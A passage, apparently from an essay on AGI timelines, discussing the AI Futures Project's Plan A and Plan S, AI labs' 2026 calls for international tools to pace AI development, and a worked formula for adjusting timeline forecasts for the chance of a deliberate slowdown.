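The delay can't last forever. Arms control agreements often break down, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years by Astral Codex Ten's count. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might be able to build a dangerous AI with them after a little over a decade. Better chips and methods would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. The plan therefore aims to make use of the delay within a decade or two.

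Readers objected to several parts of Plan A. One thought it unrealistic to assume that American leaders would accept the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and considered a government takeover of the AI companies more likely. Another, commenting on the forum version of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, expected researchers to discover a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controlling large data centres much less useful. That reader wanted to restrict the publication of AI research, which Plan A would make public.

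A contributor to the project preferred heavy limits on the supply of computing power, and thought these alone might gain 15 to 30 years. The scenario also includes a Plan S, a longer halt that one author conceded "might even be better than Plan A". These disagreements are about how much time the world needs, which depends more on how hard it is to make AI safe than on when AGI would otherwise arrive.

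One weakness of *AI 2040* as a hedge is that it assumes there is time to negotiate in the late 2020s. If AI can take over AI research in 2027, as the team forecast four months later, the inspection equipment may not be ready. The August proposals cover that case better because the government could order a pause without that equipment. At the other extreme, Astral Codex Ten accepts that the plan doesn't matter much either way if AI would bring only modest inventions in the 2040s. In that case, preparing the plan would have used few resources compared with the far greater amount needed to carry it out.

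### When the date is partly a choice

Most hedging involves preparing for AGI without trying to change when it arrives. By summer 2026, many people building AI wanted to be able to change the timing. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could make it possible to slow development "when needed", a week after a similar statement from Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

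On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressed that the signers were asking for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. People who disagreed about when AGI would arrive could therefore sign the same statement.

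The companies wanted government help because none could safely slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but if it stops while its rivals continue, it falls behind and the danger remains.

Wiblin's change of mind that month shows that someone can support slowing AI without being sure that AGI is near. Even after moving his forecast earlier, he saw a "very real chance" that the transition would take until the mid-2030s. He expected progress to slow after 2030, when the AI industry would be using a huge share of the world's chips. But he thought even 2036 would leave very little time to prepare, so extra years would be valuable whether AGI arrived then or sooner.

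The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so anyone using them to plan a career or a budget should adjust for the chance of one, *s*:

$$P = (1-s)\,p_{\text{fast}} + s\,p_{\text{slow}}$$

Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2030 if development continues at full speed, and a 10% chance if governments slow it down. If there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, the overall chance of AGI before 2030 is 47.5%. A campaign that raised the chance of a slowdown from 25% to 35% would lower the overall chance to 42.5%.

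The full-speed forecast is the right one for deciding whether to slow down, because it describes what would happen without a slowdown. If a forecast already allowed for government action, officials might see its late date and conclude that they didn't need to act. A late date can also prove wrong if the slowdown fails, and in this example AGI still has almost an even chance of arriving before 2030. Supporters of a slowdown therefore need people preparing for early AGI too.

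They also need people willing to work on agreements for a long time before anyone signs one. In an interview that Wiblin (2026) published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalled how the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear bombers. Each side had to prove it had destroyed its aircraft, and somebody eventually thought of sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes could see. Ord said people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time.
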